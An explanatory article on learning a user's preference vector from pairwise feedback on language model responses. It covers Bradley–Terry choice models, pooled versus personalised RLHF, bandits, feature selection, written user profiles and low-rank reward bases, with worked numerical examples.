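# Learning a user's preference vector from feedback on language model responses, and tailoring responses to it

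## What a preference vector is and what it is for

A preference vector is a short list of numbers that describes one person's taste in a large language model's responses. Each number is a weight for how much that person values one measurable feature of a response, such as its level of detail or its formality. A system can use the weights to predict which of two responses the person would pick, and to choose or write responses to suit that person's taste. It usually has to learn the weights from feedback, since few people could write them down.

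Suppose two people ask the same model how a heat pump works. Ines wants the whole refrigerant cycle explained in everyday language, while Paul wants three sentences in textbook language. Developers have mostly trained language models without distinguishing between such users. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward model, a function that gives each response a score, so that the preferred responses score higher. They then train the language model to write high-scoring text. The reward model takes only the prompt and the response as inputs, not the identity of the person who chose. If Ines and Paul vote in opposite directions on the same pair, no single score per response can match both votes. The best fit predicts the vote of a person drawn at random, which reflects an average preference that possibly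 nobody holds.

Real users disagree in this way. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) used votes on the comparison website Arena to estimate users' preferences. They estimated that a user of average tastes would prefer a response with a table to an otherwise identical one without it 54% of the time. They also estimated that 42% of users prefer the response without the table, and that 46% dislike emoji.

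### The linear reward and the Bradley–Terry model

The feature vector φ(x,y) is the list of numbers that describe response y to prompt x. The preference vector θ holds one weight per feature. Multiply each feature by its weight, add up the products, and the result is the user's reward for that response:

reward = θ·φ(x,y) = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + …

Suppose responses have two features, detail and formality, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Ines has the preference vector θ = (1.0, −0.5), so she likes detail and mildly dislikes formality. Response A is thorough and casual, with features (0.8, 0.2). Response B is brief and fairly formal, with features (0.2, 0.6). Her reward is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 for A and 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 for B. Only the difference between these rewards is meaningful.

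To get from rewards to behaviour we need a rule for choices. A pairwise comparison is one user's choice between two responses to the same prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model gives its probability:

P(user picks A over B) = σ(reward of A − reward of B), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t).

The logistic function σ turns the gap between two rewards into a number between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. With a linear reward, the gap depends only on θ and z, the difference between the two feature vectors. Here z = (0.6, −0.4), so θ·z = 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, and Ines picks A with probability σ(0.8) = 0.69. If a feature has the same value in both responses, its entry in z is 0, so a comparison between two equally detailed responses gives no information about her taste for detail.

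The other 31% of the time Ines picks B, perhaps because she is in a hurry, or because B had a good joke, which neither feature measures. A longer θ in the same direction makes such choices less frequent. A user with θ = (2.0, −1.0) ranks every pair of responses as Ines does, but picks A 83% of the time.

Suppose Paul has the opposite vector to Ines, (−1.0, 0.5), so that he picks A with probability 0.31, and that 70% of users are like Ines and 30% like Paul. A random user then picks A with probability 0.58. A pooled reward model fitted to enough of their votes predicts 0.58 for everybody, which is off by 0.11 for Ines and by 0.27 for Paul. This prediction lies 70% of the way from Paul's probability to Ines's, so the smaller group always gets the larger error, and that error grows as the majority grows. In *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, Li, Zhou and colleagues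 (2024) prove this in general and call the pooled rule majority voting. The name describes the responses users receive better than it describes the fitted model, because the model still predicts 0.58 but a system that serves the higher-scoring response serves A to everyone.

Most prompts admit many more than two responses, and there the pooled fit follows a known voting rule. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out the result for the ideal case of unlimited comparisons and a free score for each response. At the best fit, each response's average predicted win rate has to equal its average observed win rate. The scores therefore rank responses by how often a random user prefers them to a random alternative, which voting theorists call the Borda score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) derives the same rule for the case where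 the annotator's identity is the hidden variable. Borda rewards broad, mild acceptability, so a compromise that nobody minds can outrank a response that half the users love. As a way to run a committee this has its defenders. It is a strange way to answer Paul, who is the only person reading. (Li and colleagues grant that a shared preference may be a reasonable assumption for matters such as factuality and safety. Their objection concerns style and other things on which people legitimately differ.)

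### Predicting, selecting and shaping

A system can put a preference vector to three uses, and they make different demands on it.

Predicting a user's choice between two given responses means computing σ(θ·z). This use is the easiest to check, because we can hold back some of the user's comparisons and count how often the vector predicts them correctly.

Selecting means scoring several candidate responses and serving the one with the highest θ·φ. If the candidates also include a response C at (0.9, 0.9), which is exhaustive and stiff, Ines's reward for it is 0.45, so A is still served, at 0.7. Only the order at the top has to be right, but the served response can never be better than the best candidate.

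Shaping means producing a new response to fit the vector, for example by putting the user's tastes into the prompt as an instruction, or by steering the text toward high reward during generation. A linear reward has no peak, so if some detail is good, more detail always earns a higher reward, up to whatever limit the scale or the language model imposes. Shaping therefore pushes toward responses unlike any the user gave feedback on. It can still produce responses that users prefer. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) learned vectors for 28 volunteers from 15 comparisons each, and the volunteers then preferred the tailored responses to GPT-4o's ordinary ones 67% of the time.

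### Bandits and regret

A system that learns the vector while serving the user gets feedback only on the responses it shows. Statisticians call such a learner a bandit, after the slot machine, and call its options arms. *Conversational Contextual Bandit* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2019) describes a version in which the learner receives a set of arms in each round, each with a feature vector φ, shows one of them, and observes a reward equal to θ·φ plus random noise. The learner has to balance exploitation, showing what looks best so far, against exploration, showing something uncertain in order to learn. Without exploration it may never discover that Ines likes worked examples, but if it only explores, it will show her many responses she does not want. A common compromise is to add a bonus to each arm's estimated reward for how uncertain the estimate is, then show the arm with the highest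 total.

Regret is the expected reward lost during learning, summed over all rounds. Each round adds the expected reward of the best available response minus that of the one shown. Each time the learner shows Ines B when it could have shown A, regret rises by 0.8. If it makes that mistake ten times and then never again, its regret stays at 8, whereas a learner that tosses a coin between the two adds 0.4 per round on average for as long as it runs. The definition changes slightly in a dueling bandit, where the system shows two responses and asks the user to choose one. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) counts the shortfall of both responses. Showing A beside B then adds 0.8 even though Ines can pick A. Since the two responses must differ, even a learner that knew θ perfectly would usually have some regret, and the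 paper subtracts this unavoidable part when comparing methods.

### Where the idea comes from

The choice rule is much older than language models. Ernst Zermelo proposed it for chess tournaments in 1929, two years after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published a similar rule based on the normal distribution. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at it again in 1952. Bradley was interested in food, and his *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation* (1953) explains that tasters' scores are hard to compare because some tasters use the full range of the scale and others only a small part of it. Two food scientists he quotes called the result a "rubber yardstick". Asking only which of two samples is better avoids this problem, and designers of language model feedback still rely on that argument.

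Bradley and Terry gave each item a positive worth π and set the probability of choosing i over j at πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ), which is the logistic formula above with log π as the reward. One of their first examples shows the problem with pooling. Two judges compared roast pork from pigs on three diets, tasting each pair of diets five times. The first judge picked diet 1 in one of ten comparisons, and the second picked it in seven of ten. The fitted worths reprinted in *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) give a probability of preferring diet 2 to diet 1 of 0.90 for the first judge, 0.36 for the second, and 0.63 for the pooled data, which fits neither judge. A test on the pooled votes finds no evidence that the diets differ (a chi-square of 1.07 on 2 degrees of freedom). A test for disagreement between the judges gives 8.50, also on 2 degrees of freedom, a value that chance alone would reach about once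 in seventy tries. Thirty tastings is a small sample, but anyone who looked only at the total would have concluded that diet made no difference to taste, because the judges' fairly clear preferences cancelled out.

That model gives every item its own worth, so it cannot estimate the worth of an item that nobody has tasted. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Bradley Terry model* records an extension by A. Springall that removes this limit by writing log π as a weighted sum of the item's measured properties. Giving each judge a separate set of weights produces the linear reward of this section.

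Recommender systems developed per-person weights separately. The Adaptive Place Advisor, a spoken restaurant guide first published in 2004, kept a profile of each user's habits. Thompson, Göker and Langley (2011), in *A Personalized System for Conversational Recommendations*, give a sample profile with weights of 0.4 on cuisine, 0.2 on price and 0.1 on parking, together with a probability for each value, such as 0.35 for Italian food. To score a restaurant, the program multiplied weight by probability, summed over the attributes, and scaled the total by how often the user had accepted that restaurant before. It learned the profile from ordinary conversations instead of a questionnaire, and its users found a restaurant in less time and fewer exchanges than a control group using a version that did not adapt. Zhang and colleagues later added conversation to a bandit algorithm. Their system occasionally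 asks about a key term, such as "basketball", because one answer is relevant to many articles. *A Multi-Agent Conversational Bandit Approach to Online Evaluation and Selection* (2025) applies this design to language model responses.

Personalised RLHF is the most recent line of work. P-RLHF, the method of Li and colleagues, gives each user an embedding, a block of learned numbers that the language model processes before the prompt as if it were extra words. In one version, the embedding is a component common to all users plus a personal offset. In their first experiment, half of the training objective used the personal embedding and half used the common one, so that the model could also respond sensibly to new users. In another version, each user's embedding is a weighted mixture of a few shared blocks. These weights closely resemble a preference vector, though they multiply learned blocks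 rather than named features.

In their first experiment, Li and colleagues took ten annotators of Reddit summaries and relabelled the data so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter. The trained model wrote long summaries for the seven and empty ones for the three. Li and colleagues count the empty summaries as correct, and they are the best response under a rule that always favours the shorter text, though no human reader wants one. The training data contained no empty summaries, so the result also shows that tailoring can lead a model to produce responses unlike any in the feedback.

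They also trained P-RLHF on PRISM, a dataset of conversations with 1,500 people from 75 countries. Its responses won 62% to 66% of comparisons against a model that had the same written user profiles but no learned embeddings. The test covered 76 samples from 20 users, with GPT-4o judging in place of the users. A tie counted as a win for both sides, so two equally good models would each score somewhere above 50%. A larger run on 256 conversation turns from 70 users gave 65% for a variant with no written profile. P-RLHF seems to do better, but the size of the gain is hard to tell from these figures. The following year, Shenfeld and colleagues returned to an explicit "preference vector", made up of a user's weights on a small set of scoring functions shared by all users.

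### Two assumptions

All of this leans on two claims about people, and both are open to doubt.

One assumption is that a few stable numbers describe a person's taste. Ines's weights must stay the same, but the style she wants can vary, because φ depends on the prompt as well as the response. A feature such as "suits a quick factual question" can account for some of that variation. Puech and colleagues assume stable weights only within a single session, which is 24 questions long in their tutoring benchmark. Assuming that weights are stable over months is a much stronger claim, and data with few votes per person cannot settle whether it is true. Fradkin and colleagues treat each vote as independent, and they note that the variation they measure between users may partly come from the same user changing from one vote to the next.

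The other claim is that feedback equals the vector's prediction plus noise that averages to zero. If y is 1 when the user picks A and 0 when she picks B, then y = σ(θ·z) + η, where η is the noise. The predicted probability that Ines picks A is 0.69, so η is 0.31 when she picks A and −0.69 when she picks B. Weighted by the probability of each choice, these values average to zero. The guarantees of many online methods also require η to be sub-Gaussian, a precise condition that makes large values rare.

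If the first claim fails, the second does too. If the pooled model's prediction of 0.58 replaces Paul's own 0.31, the supposed noise in his choices averages −0.27. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) describes the standard single fit as treating differences between users as noise around one agreed ranking. Collecting more votes from Paul would make the −0.27 easier to measure, but would not bring it closer to zero as long as the prediction stays at 0.58.

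## Choosing the features that describe a response

A preference vector can express only the tastes its features measure. Leaving out a feature, like pooling users, can make the model treat a person's taste as noise. Suppose Ines loves jokes, but the features measure only detail and formality. If two responses match on both and only one contains a joke, the model predicts a 0.5 probability that she picks the one with the joke, however often she does. The error is harder to spot if jokes mostly appear in casual responses. The fit then exaggerates her dislike of formality, and the system gives her casual responses without jokes.

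### Attributes with names

The easiest features to compute are those a program can count. Fradkin and colleagues describe the style of each response with thirteen numbers. A script computes the length, a standard readability score, and the counts of lists, headers and bold spans, and it checks for tables, links and emojis. A language model labels tone and hedging. Users differ sharply on some of these features. The weight on links averages roughly zero but has a standard deviation of 1.5 across users. With all else equal, a user one standard deviation above the average picks a response with a link over one without it 81% of the time, and a user one below does so 17% of the time. This preference rarely decides a vote, though, because only 4% of the responses contain a link.

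Features that a script can count don't capture the content of a response, including its accuracy. Accuracy had the largest effect on votes, so Fradkin and colleagues had a second language model grade it for every response from 0 to 10. If two responses come from the same model and have the same style, but one is graded 7 and the other 3, a user with average tastes picks the higher-graded one 73% of the time.

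*FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to choose the features. It starts from a questionnaire of fewer than 100 questions, each with several responses, which every user answers. GPT-4o receives the whole questionnaire, without any user's choices, and proposes 20 features with a description of each one's low and high ends. "Humorous tone", for example, runs from completely serious to highly playful. A smaller language model then scores every response on every feature from 1 to 5. FaST averages the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, so if the model assigns probability 0.4 to a score of 3 and 0.6 to a score of 4, the feature's value is 3.6. Using only the most probable score lowered accuracy in one set-up from 71% to 62%.

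The last step fits one weight per feature to each user's choices. Since the user picks a favourite among K responses, the choice rule is a many-way version of Bradley–Terry:

P(user picks y) = e^(θ·φ(x,y)) / [e^(θ·φ(x,y₁)) + … + e^(θ·φ(x,y_K))]

With K = 2 this is the logistic formula again.

One test used 100 general-knowledge questions with four responses each. The eight simulated users covered every combination of child-friendly or expert, concise or detailed, and funny or cold. After 50 questions, the fitted weights predicted 75% of choices on unseen questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. A reward model fine-tuned on the same choices predicted 72%, although it scored almost 100% on its training questions. In a second test, with fantasy characters choosing among three actions, the fitted weights got 69% and the reward model 64%. Fitting the weights for the eight users took about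 7 seconds on a CPU, compared with 50 minutes on a GPU for the reward model. The 7 seconds don't include scoring the responses, which also needed a GPU but only has to be done once for all users.

Some of the features GPT-4o listed for the general-knowledge test are sensible, such as humorous tone, technical jargon and use of analogies. Others, such as "biological focus" and "evolutionary perspective", can hardly vary much among four answers to "What is civil engineering?". The list has no feature for length, although half the users wanted concise answers and half wanted detailed ones. The closest is "precision", which covers how precise and detailed an explanation is. A word count could easily have filled this gap. GPT-4o also wrote the responses and simulated the users, which may have made it easier for it to name the features that mattered.

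*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) instead derives the list of features from people's choices. A language model reads ten comparisons at a time, including which response the person chose, and proposes features that explain the difference. One run produced twelve features, including "unwarranted personal assumptions". Using people's choices should keep irrelevant features off the list. It also makes the features depend on those particular people, so a fair test needs different people, and the study does use held-out participants.

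### Text embeddings

A text embedding removes the need for a list of features. An embedding model turns any text into a fixed number of values, usually hundreds or thousands, and gives similar values to texts with similar meanings. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) uses an embedding model to measure how much users' messages differ. In preference learning, one call to an embedding model gives the feature vector φ for a response on any topic.

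Closeness in meaning is a poor guide to which response a user will prefer. Two correct explanations of a heat pump, one in chatty prose and one in textbook language, mean much the same thing and so have similar embeddings, but Ines and Paul care about the difference in style. The embedding probably does encode that difference, but it is spread across many values that mostly reflect the topic, so the system has to learn from the user's feedback which combinations matter. Developers can narrow the search beforehand if they have votes from many people. Fradkin and colleagues do this for prompts by reducing each prompt's embedding to three scores, chosen to predict how winning responses differ from losing ones. Other researchers use many users' choices to learn the features of the responses.

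Sparse autoencoders fall somewhere between embeddings and named attributes. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a very long list of features, only a few of which are active on any one text. *SparseRM* (2025) keeps the features most closely tied to preference. On a truthfulness benchmark, the top ten included one labelled "Joking, kidding, pranks, fooling" and another labelled "WRONG, untrue remarks". In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), GPT-4o labels a feature by describing the texts that activate it. Such a label is a guess made after the feature has been learned, whereas in FaST the description comes first and the scoring model has to follow it. Both autoencoder systems model preferences in general, but one could fit personal weights to their features in the same way.

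### Features that depend on the prompt

The feature vector φ can incorporate the prompt in more than one way. Puech and colleagues choose among six teaching personas, each a standing instruction to the language model to teach in a certain style. Their φ describes a persona and a question together in seven numbers. Six identify the persona, and the seventh is another model's rating of how well the persona's style suits the question. These features can be computed before any answer is generated, so the system generates only the two answers it shows. The ratings cost about three cents per thousand questions.

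Take two of the personas, a rigorous prover and a step-by-step coach, and a student with a weight of 0.5 on the prover, 0 on the coach and 1 on the suitability rating. With made-up ratings, the student's rewards are:

| Question | Prover | Coach |
|---|---|---|
| Define a limit | 0.5 + 1.0 = **1.5** | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 |
| Compute this limit | 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 | 0 + 0.9 = **0.9** |

The same θ gives the higher score to a proof for the definition and to numbered steps for the computation. A student with a weight of 3 on the prover would get proofs for both.

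A single rating cannot represent a student who wants proofs only in geometry, unless the ratings happen to follow that pattern. In the tutoring benchmark that uses these features, between 41% and 57% of the variation in simulated students' scores for the personas was specific to individual questions, though part of that variation came from inconsistency in the model simulating the students.

A more general method is to multiply response features by prompt features. Fradkin and colleagues multiply thirteen style features by three prompt scores, which gives 39 products. One product lets the preference for length vary with the prompt. When its prompt score rises by one standard deviation, the average user's chance of picking the longer response rises from 60% to 66%. The researchers estimate the 39 weights once for all users, from 115,396 votes, so the weights do not have to be learned for each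 new user. But this assumes that a given prompt shifts everyone's preferences by the same amount.

Features computed in advance also miss how a response turns out. Fradkin and colleagues predicted the features of ten language models' responses from the prompt and picked a model on that basis. According to the preferences they fitted, the picks beat the best single model's responses 50% of the time, which is no improvement. Adding a taste vector learned from 40 of the user's choices raised this to 54%. Choosing among all ten finished responses using the user's exact tastes gave 65%. One reason for the poor result is that one model's responses to the same prompt vary in value to the user by about as much as the advantage the system was meant to exploit. A persona is an explicit instruction, so its effect on style should be easier to predict than the habits of ten models, but how much easier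 is an open question.

### More features need more answers

Each added feature lets θ represent the user's preferences in more detail, but also adds a weight to learn from the user's feedback. An answer to a pairwise comparison provides at most one bit of information, and placing a weight in one of four equally likely ranges takes two bits. Placing 20 independent weights this precisely therefore takes at least 40 answers, and placing 1,000, one for each value in an embedding, takes at least 2,000.

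Real answers carry much less than a bit, because people are inconsistent. Suppose a new user is equally likely to have Ines's tastes or Paul's, and the system shows responses A and B from the heat pump example. The uncertainty in a choice with probability p is its entropy,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Before the user answers, the probability of A is 0.5, which is one bit of uncertainty. If the user's identity were known, H(0.69) = 0.89 bits would remain, so the answer gives only 0.11 bits about who the user is. Telling the two users apart takes a full bit, which requires at least ten such answers.

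In the general-knowledge test, FaST kept its accuracy with only 16 answers per user, fewer than this arithmetic seems to require. A choice among four responses carries at most two bits, so 16 answers carry at most 32, too few to determine 20 weights. But the test was an easy case, with only eight simulated users built from three either-or tastes, and three bits are enough to identify one of eight. A fit can also predict choices well with several weights badly wrong, if the features concerned rarely vary or tend to vary together. The number of answers a system needs thus depends on how many ways its users differ. Doubling the list to 40 features left test accuracy at 75.3%.

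### A written profile instead of a vector

The main alternative to a vector is a short written description of the user. One language model writes it from the user's history, and another reads it alongside the prompt. Nobody has to choose features in advance, because the description can mention anything that words can express. *RLPF* (2024) argues for written descriptions over embeddings because users can read and edit them, and trains the first model to write descriptions that predict what users do.

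*Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025) presents PLUS, a method that trains a summariser and a reward model together. The summariser produces a summary of the user from a few of their past choices. The reward model scores each response using that summary, and the Bradley–Terry rule turns the scores of two responses into the probability that the user prefers one to the other. Training alternates between the two models. While the summariser is fixed, the reward model learns to give the user's actual choices a higher probability, as in ordinary RLHF. While the reward model is fixed, the summariser learns by trial and error. Its reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gives to the user's actual choice, so a summary that leads to a probability of 0.8 gets a reward of −0.22, and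 one that leaves it at 0.5 gets −0.69.

A toy dataset in which half the users prefer to read about cats and half about dogs shows the effect. An untrained summariser described one user as preferring "short, factual information", which doesn't help tell the two groups apart. The trained summariser described the same user as interested in cats.

Nam and colleagues compared PLUS with a pooled reward model, with a method that compresses the user's past choices into a vector of 512 learned numbers, and with putting the past choices in the reward model's prompt. The table gives the percentage of held-out choices that each method predicted correctly, with the same small language model as the reward model in every case. The UltraFeedback tests use simulated users who differ in which qualities they value, such as helpfulness or honesty, while the users in PRISM are real people.

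| Test | Pooled | Learned vector | Past choices in prompt | PLUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats or dogs | 44.1 | 100 | 100 | 99.8 |
| UltraFeedback, two qualities | 58.1 | 58.4 | 59.6 | 69.4 |
| UltraFeedback, four qualities | 52.7 | 55.3 | 57.3 | 61.8 |
| PRISM, known users | 59.8 | 60.4 | 60.1 | 62.9 |
| PRISM, new users | 62.9 | 59.1 | 60.6 | 59.7 |

The enormous gain on cats and dogs is weak evidence for PLUS, because any method with access to the user's history solves that test. The two-quality test is much better evidence. There PLUS matched a reward model that was told each user's true preference (69.0%). This depended on training the summariser, since a larger reward model reached only 59.3% with summaries from GPT-4o, which had no such training. On PRISM, which uses real people's preferences, the gain was only three points, and each figure has a standard error of around 1.5 points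 because the test has about 1,000 comparisons. For people absent from the training data, PLUS did worse than a model that ignored the user.

This comparison isn't evidence against named features, since its vector has 512 numbers that nobody chose or labelled. Thonet and colleagues come closer to testing named features directly against a written description of the user. In one of their baselines, a small language model writes the description from the same questionnaire answers. This baseline predicted choices with 38% accuracy, against 75% for FaST. They attribute its low score to the awkward task of answering with a response's number. In writing responses to the general-knowledge questions, the baseline did nearly as well as FaST. A GPT-4o-mini judge preferred its responses to untailored ones 70% of the time, against 74% for a version of FaST that fine-tuned a separate model for each user.

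The best argument for profiles is probably that they are portable. A summary fits into any language model's prompt, whereas a vector needs the features and software built around it. With PLUS summaries, GPT-4o's responses to new PRISM users beat its ordinary ones 72% of the time, as judged by a reward model trained on the users' survey answers rather than by people. The summaries also raised GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting new users' choices from 66% to 72%. GPT-4.1 scored 74% with or without them, so summaries may help stronger models less. Details from a profile can also leak into responses. One user who asked about the appeal of owning cats was told that feline autonomy "might specifically resonate with your appreciation for independence".

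Profiles are more readable than embeddings, but their advantage over named features is smaller. A user can understand a feature such as "humour: high" and turn it down, and Thonet and colleagues suggest letting people opt out of individual features.

Profiles can also adapt to situations that no feature designer foresaw. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *P-GenRM* that a fixed set of criteria cannot capture the preferences of someone who wants brevity while driving and expressiveness in casual conversation. Their model writes a new persona and a weighted scoring rubric for each query. On real votes from Arena, it correctly predicted 72.7% of choices, against 69.8% for a method with an unchanging persona, 67.2% for a pooled reward model and 58.1% for the learned-vector method, with standard errors of about two points. A linear model could represent the driver's preference with a feature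 that multiplies "length" by "is driving", but its designer would have to include that feature in advance.

Vectors are better suited than profiles to constant revision. Fitting a vector is a convex problem, so the software can't get stuck on a solution that is only locally best, and a new answer changes only a few weights. To revise a profile, a language model has to process the history again. P-GenRM achieved its best result, 75.9%, by combining 24 rounds of scoring for each response.

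Fitting a vector also gives an estimate of the error in each weight. The fit might put Ines's weight on detail at 1.0, give or take 0.2, and her weight on jokes anywhere between −1 and 2, in which case the next comparison should be between responses that differ in their jokes. A written description such as "enjoys occasional humour" has no such range. Generating several profiles and checking how far they disagree would measure the writer's consistency more than the strength of the evidence about Ines. A bandit algorithm needs the range to compute its exploration bonus.

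## Learning shared dimensions of preference from many users

If enough people have compared responses, a program can learn the features from their choices alone, without anyone naming them in advance. Suppose users who pick the longer of two explanations also tend to pick the longer of two recipes. Then length, or something correlated with it, is a dimension on which people differ. Recommender systems find dimensions of taste in a similar way. For language models, the result is a reward basis, a set of scoring functions shared by all users, with each user having their own weights on them.

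### The table of choices

The table below has one row per user and one column per pair of responses. Each cell gives the user's reward gap θ·z, followed by the probability that the user picks the first response of the pair. Ines and Paul are joined by a third user, Mei, whose vector is (0.5, 1.0), so she likes formality twice as much as detail. The responses in the first column differ only by one unit of detail, and those in the second only by one unit of formality. The last column is the heat pump pair, with z = (0.6, −0.4).

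| | Detailed or brief | Formal or casual | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 1.0 (73%) | −0.5 (38%) | 0.8 (69%) |
| Paul | −1.0 (27%) | 0.5 (62%) | −0.8 (31%) |
| Mei | 0.5 (62%) | 1.0 (73%) | −0.1 (48%) |

In every row, the last gap is 0.6 times the first minus 0.4 times the second. With two features, any further column would also be a mixture of the first two, so anyone's gaps on two suitable pairs determine their gaps on all the others. In matrix notation the whole table is

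P = σ(ΛᵀΦ).

Each column of Λ is one user's θ, and each column of Φ is one pair's z. The logistic function σ applies to each cell separately. A table of 1,000 users and 10,000 pairs has ten million cells, but with six features the two factors contain only 66,000 numbers.

The observed data are a table A of the same shape as the unobserved P. A cell of A contains 1 if the user picked the first response and 0 if they picked the second, but most cells are empty.

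### How PReF fits both factors

PReF, the method of Shenfeld and colleagues, estimates the user vectors and the features together from A. A small language model reads a prompt and a response and outputs the J features, so it can also score responses that nobody has judged. If the features were known, finding each θ would be ordinary logistic regression. Fitting both at once is harder because the model multiplies them together, which gives the likelihood many local maxima. At some of these, the user vectors carry almost no information about the users.

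Training therefore starts from a singular value decomposition of A, which splits the table into layers and ranks them by how much of the table they account for. Each layer is the product of one number per user and one number per pair. PReF keeps the top J layers. It uses their user numbers as the initial values of Λ and their pair numbers as the initial values of Φ, and the network learns to reproduce the pair numbers from the text. When training started from random user vectors instead, results varied much more between runs on the same data, especially for new users.

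The draft is crude because it approximates the zeros and ones in A, while ΛᵀΦ should hold reward gaps, which can be any size. So PReF next adjusts the network and the user vectors together to make the observed choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry model. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test what happens if training stops before this step.

During this refinement, a penalty proportional to the squared length of each user vector discourages large weights. Without it, either the vectors or the features tended to become very large, which made the model worse at its later tasks, and results again varied more between runs. The penalty doesn't fix the scale of the vectors and features, because halving every user vector and doubling every feature leaves the predictions unchanged but cuts the penalty to a quarter. The penalty can therefore always be lowered by repeating this step.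 Training stops after 500 or 1,000 steps, which presumably keeps the features from growing without limit.

The developer chooses the number of features, J. On simulated choices built from PRISM, with 40 answers per user, accuracy improved as J rose to about six, but little after that. The strengths of the layers in the decomposition levelled off at about the same point, so a developer could use them to choose a sensible J from the data before training anything.

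### Why a single coordinate has no fixed meaning

Learned features have a drawback that named ones do not. Take any invertible matrix R. Then

ΛᵀΦ = (ΛᵀR⁻¹)(RΦ),

so the features RΦ, with user vectors adjusted to match, predict exactly the same choices as the originals. No amount of comparison data can tell the two versions apart. Statisticians call such a model non-identifiable.

For example, suppose we replace detail and formality with their sum and their difference. Ines's vector changes from (1.0, −0.5) to (0.25, 0.75), and the heat pump pair changes from (0.6, −0.4) to (0.2, 1.0). Her reward gap is still 0.05 + 0.75 = 0.8. But her first weight has dropped from 1.0 to 0.25, and it now measures how much she likes responses that are both detailed and formal.

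Distances between users aren't fixed either. The vectors of Ines and Mei are at right angles. If the formality scale were twice as wide, everyone's weight on it would halve, and the angle between the two vectors would shrink to 59 degrees, although neither woman's tastes had changed. Groups based on how close users' learned vectors are therefore depend partly on the scales that training happened to produce. For the same reason, vectors from one training run can't be used with the features from another, so a developer who retrains the basis has to refit every stored user.

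The data do determine the reward gaps, and so every prediction. To describe the learned features in words, Shenfeld and colleagues had to choose axes by convention. They took the directions along which the responses' features varied most and had GPT-4 label each one from the responses at its two ends. The labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which closely match traits they had built into the data. FaST doesn't need such a convention because it fixes what each feature means before it fits any weights.

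A further ambiguity arises if the model also learns how much each response's reward varies, as in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), because doubling every average reward and standard deviation leaves all the choice probabilities the same. The paper resolves this with a second kind of label, which records whether a single response passes each of two fixed thresholds. Together, the labels for the two thresholds determine both the average and the standard deviation.

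### Weights that cannot be negative

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses the same factorisation but requires each user's weights to be zero or more and add up to 1, so a user's reward is a weighted average of the base functions. Each base function is linear in the 4,096 numbers that an existing reward model uses to represent a response. For a new user, LoRe keeps the base functions fixed and fits only the weights.

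With this restriction, one base function cannot represent opposite tastes. Suppose the only base function measures detail. Ines can have a positive weight on it, but Paul needs a negative one, which LoRe doesn't allow. PReF allows negative weights, so it can represent both users with this one function, at +1 and −1. LoRe needs a second function that rewards brevity. If that function is the exact opposite of the first, weights of w and 1 − w give a reward of (2w − 1) × detail. Ines can then be at w = 1, Paul at w = 0, and someone indifferent to detail at w = 1/2.

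Covering every combination of likes and dislikes on J dimensions takes only J + 1 base functions rather than 2J, just as three corners of a triangle are enough to surround a point in the plane. However, each function then no longer corresponds to a single taste. A user's preferences also cannot be stronger than the base functions allow, because an average never exceeds its largest term. If every base function scores response A above response B, the model cannot represent a user who prefers B, which is a reasonable constraint for accuracy but less so for humour.

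The restriction also protects against extreme weights when a user has given few answers, much as PReF's penalty does. Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on PersonalLLM, a dataset of prompts with eight responses each. They simulated 1,000 users for training and 1,000 new ones, who gave nine answers each. In the version with the most diverse users, LoRe predicted 93% of the new users' choices, and a pooled model predicted 86%. But LoRe's central assumption was true by construction, because the simulated users scored responses by a weighted average of ten existing reward models, with weights that were never negative and added up to 1. On PRISM's real votes, with about four examples per person, Bose and colleagues reported 71% for new people, against 61% for the pooled model. Neither *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) nor *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic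 Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) reproduced that lead.

### Ideal points and encoders

A linear reward has no peak, so it cannot represent a preference for a moderate amount of detail. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) instead builds on the ideal point model, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed for human preferences. In this model, each user has a favourite point in the space of responses and prefers whichever response is closer to it. If Ines's ideal level of detail is 0.7, she prefers a response at 0.8 to one at 0.2 or 1.0.

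PAL learns a transformation of a language model's embeddings in which ordinary distance matches people's judgements. It also learns K prototype ideal points and represents each user as a weighted average of them, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. For a new user, it fits only these weights, and it can use the existing users' average weights until the new user gives a first answer.

The difference from a linear basis is smaller than it looks. Write a for the user's ideal point and expand the square:

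−‖φ − a‖² = 2a·φ − ‖φ‖² − ‖a‖².

The last term is the same for all responses, so it cancels in any comparison. The other terms form a linear reward with user vector 2a, plus one extra feature, −‖φ‖², which has the same weight for every user and creates the peak. In a second version of PAL, the ideal point depends on the prompt and an inner product replaces the distance. Bose and colleagues point out that this version is a special case of their formula.

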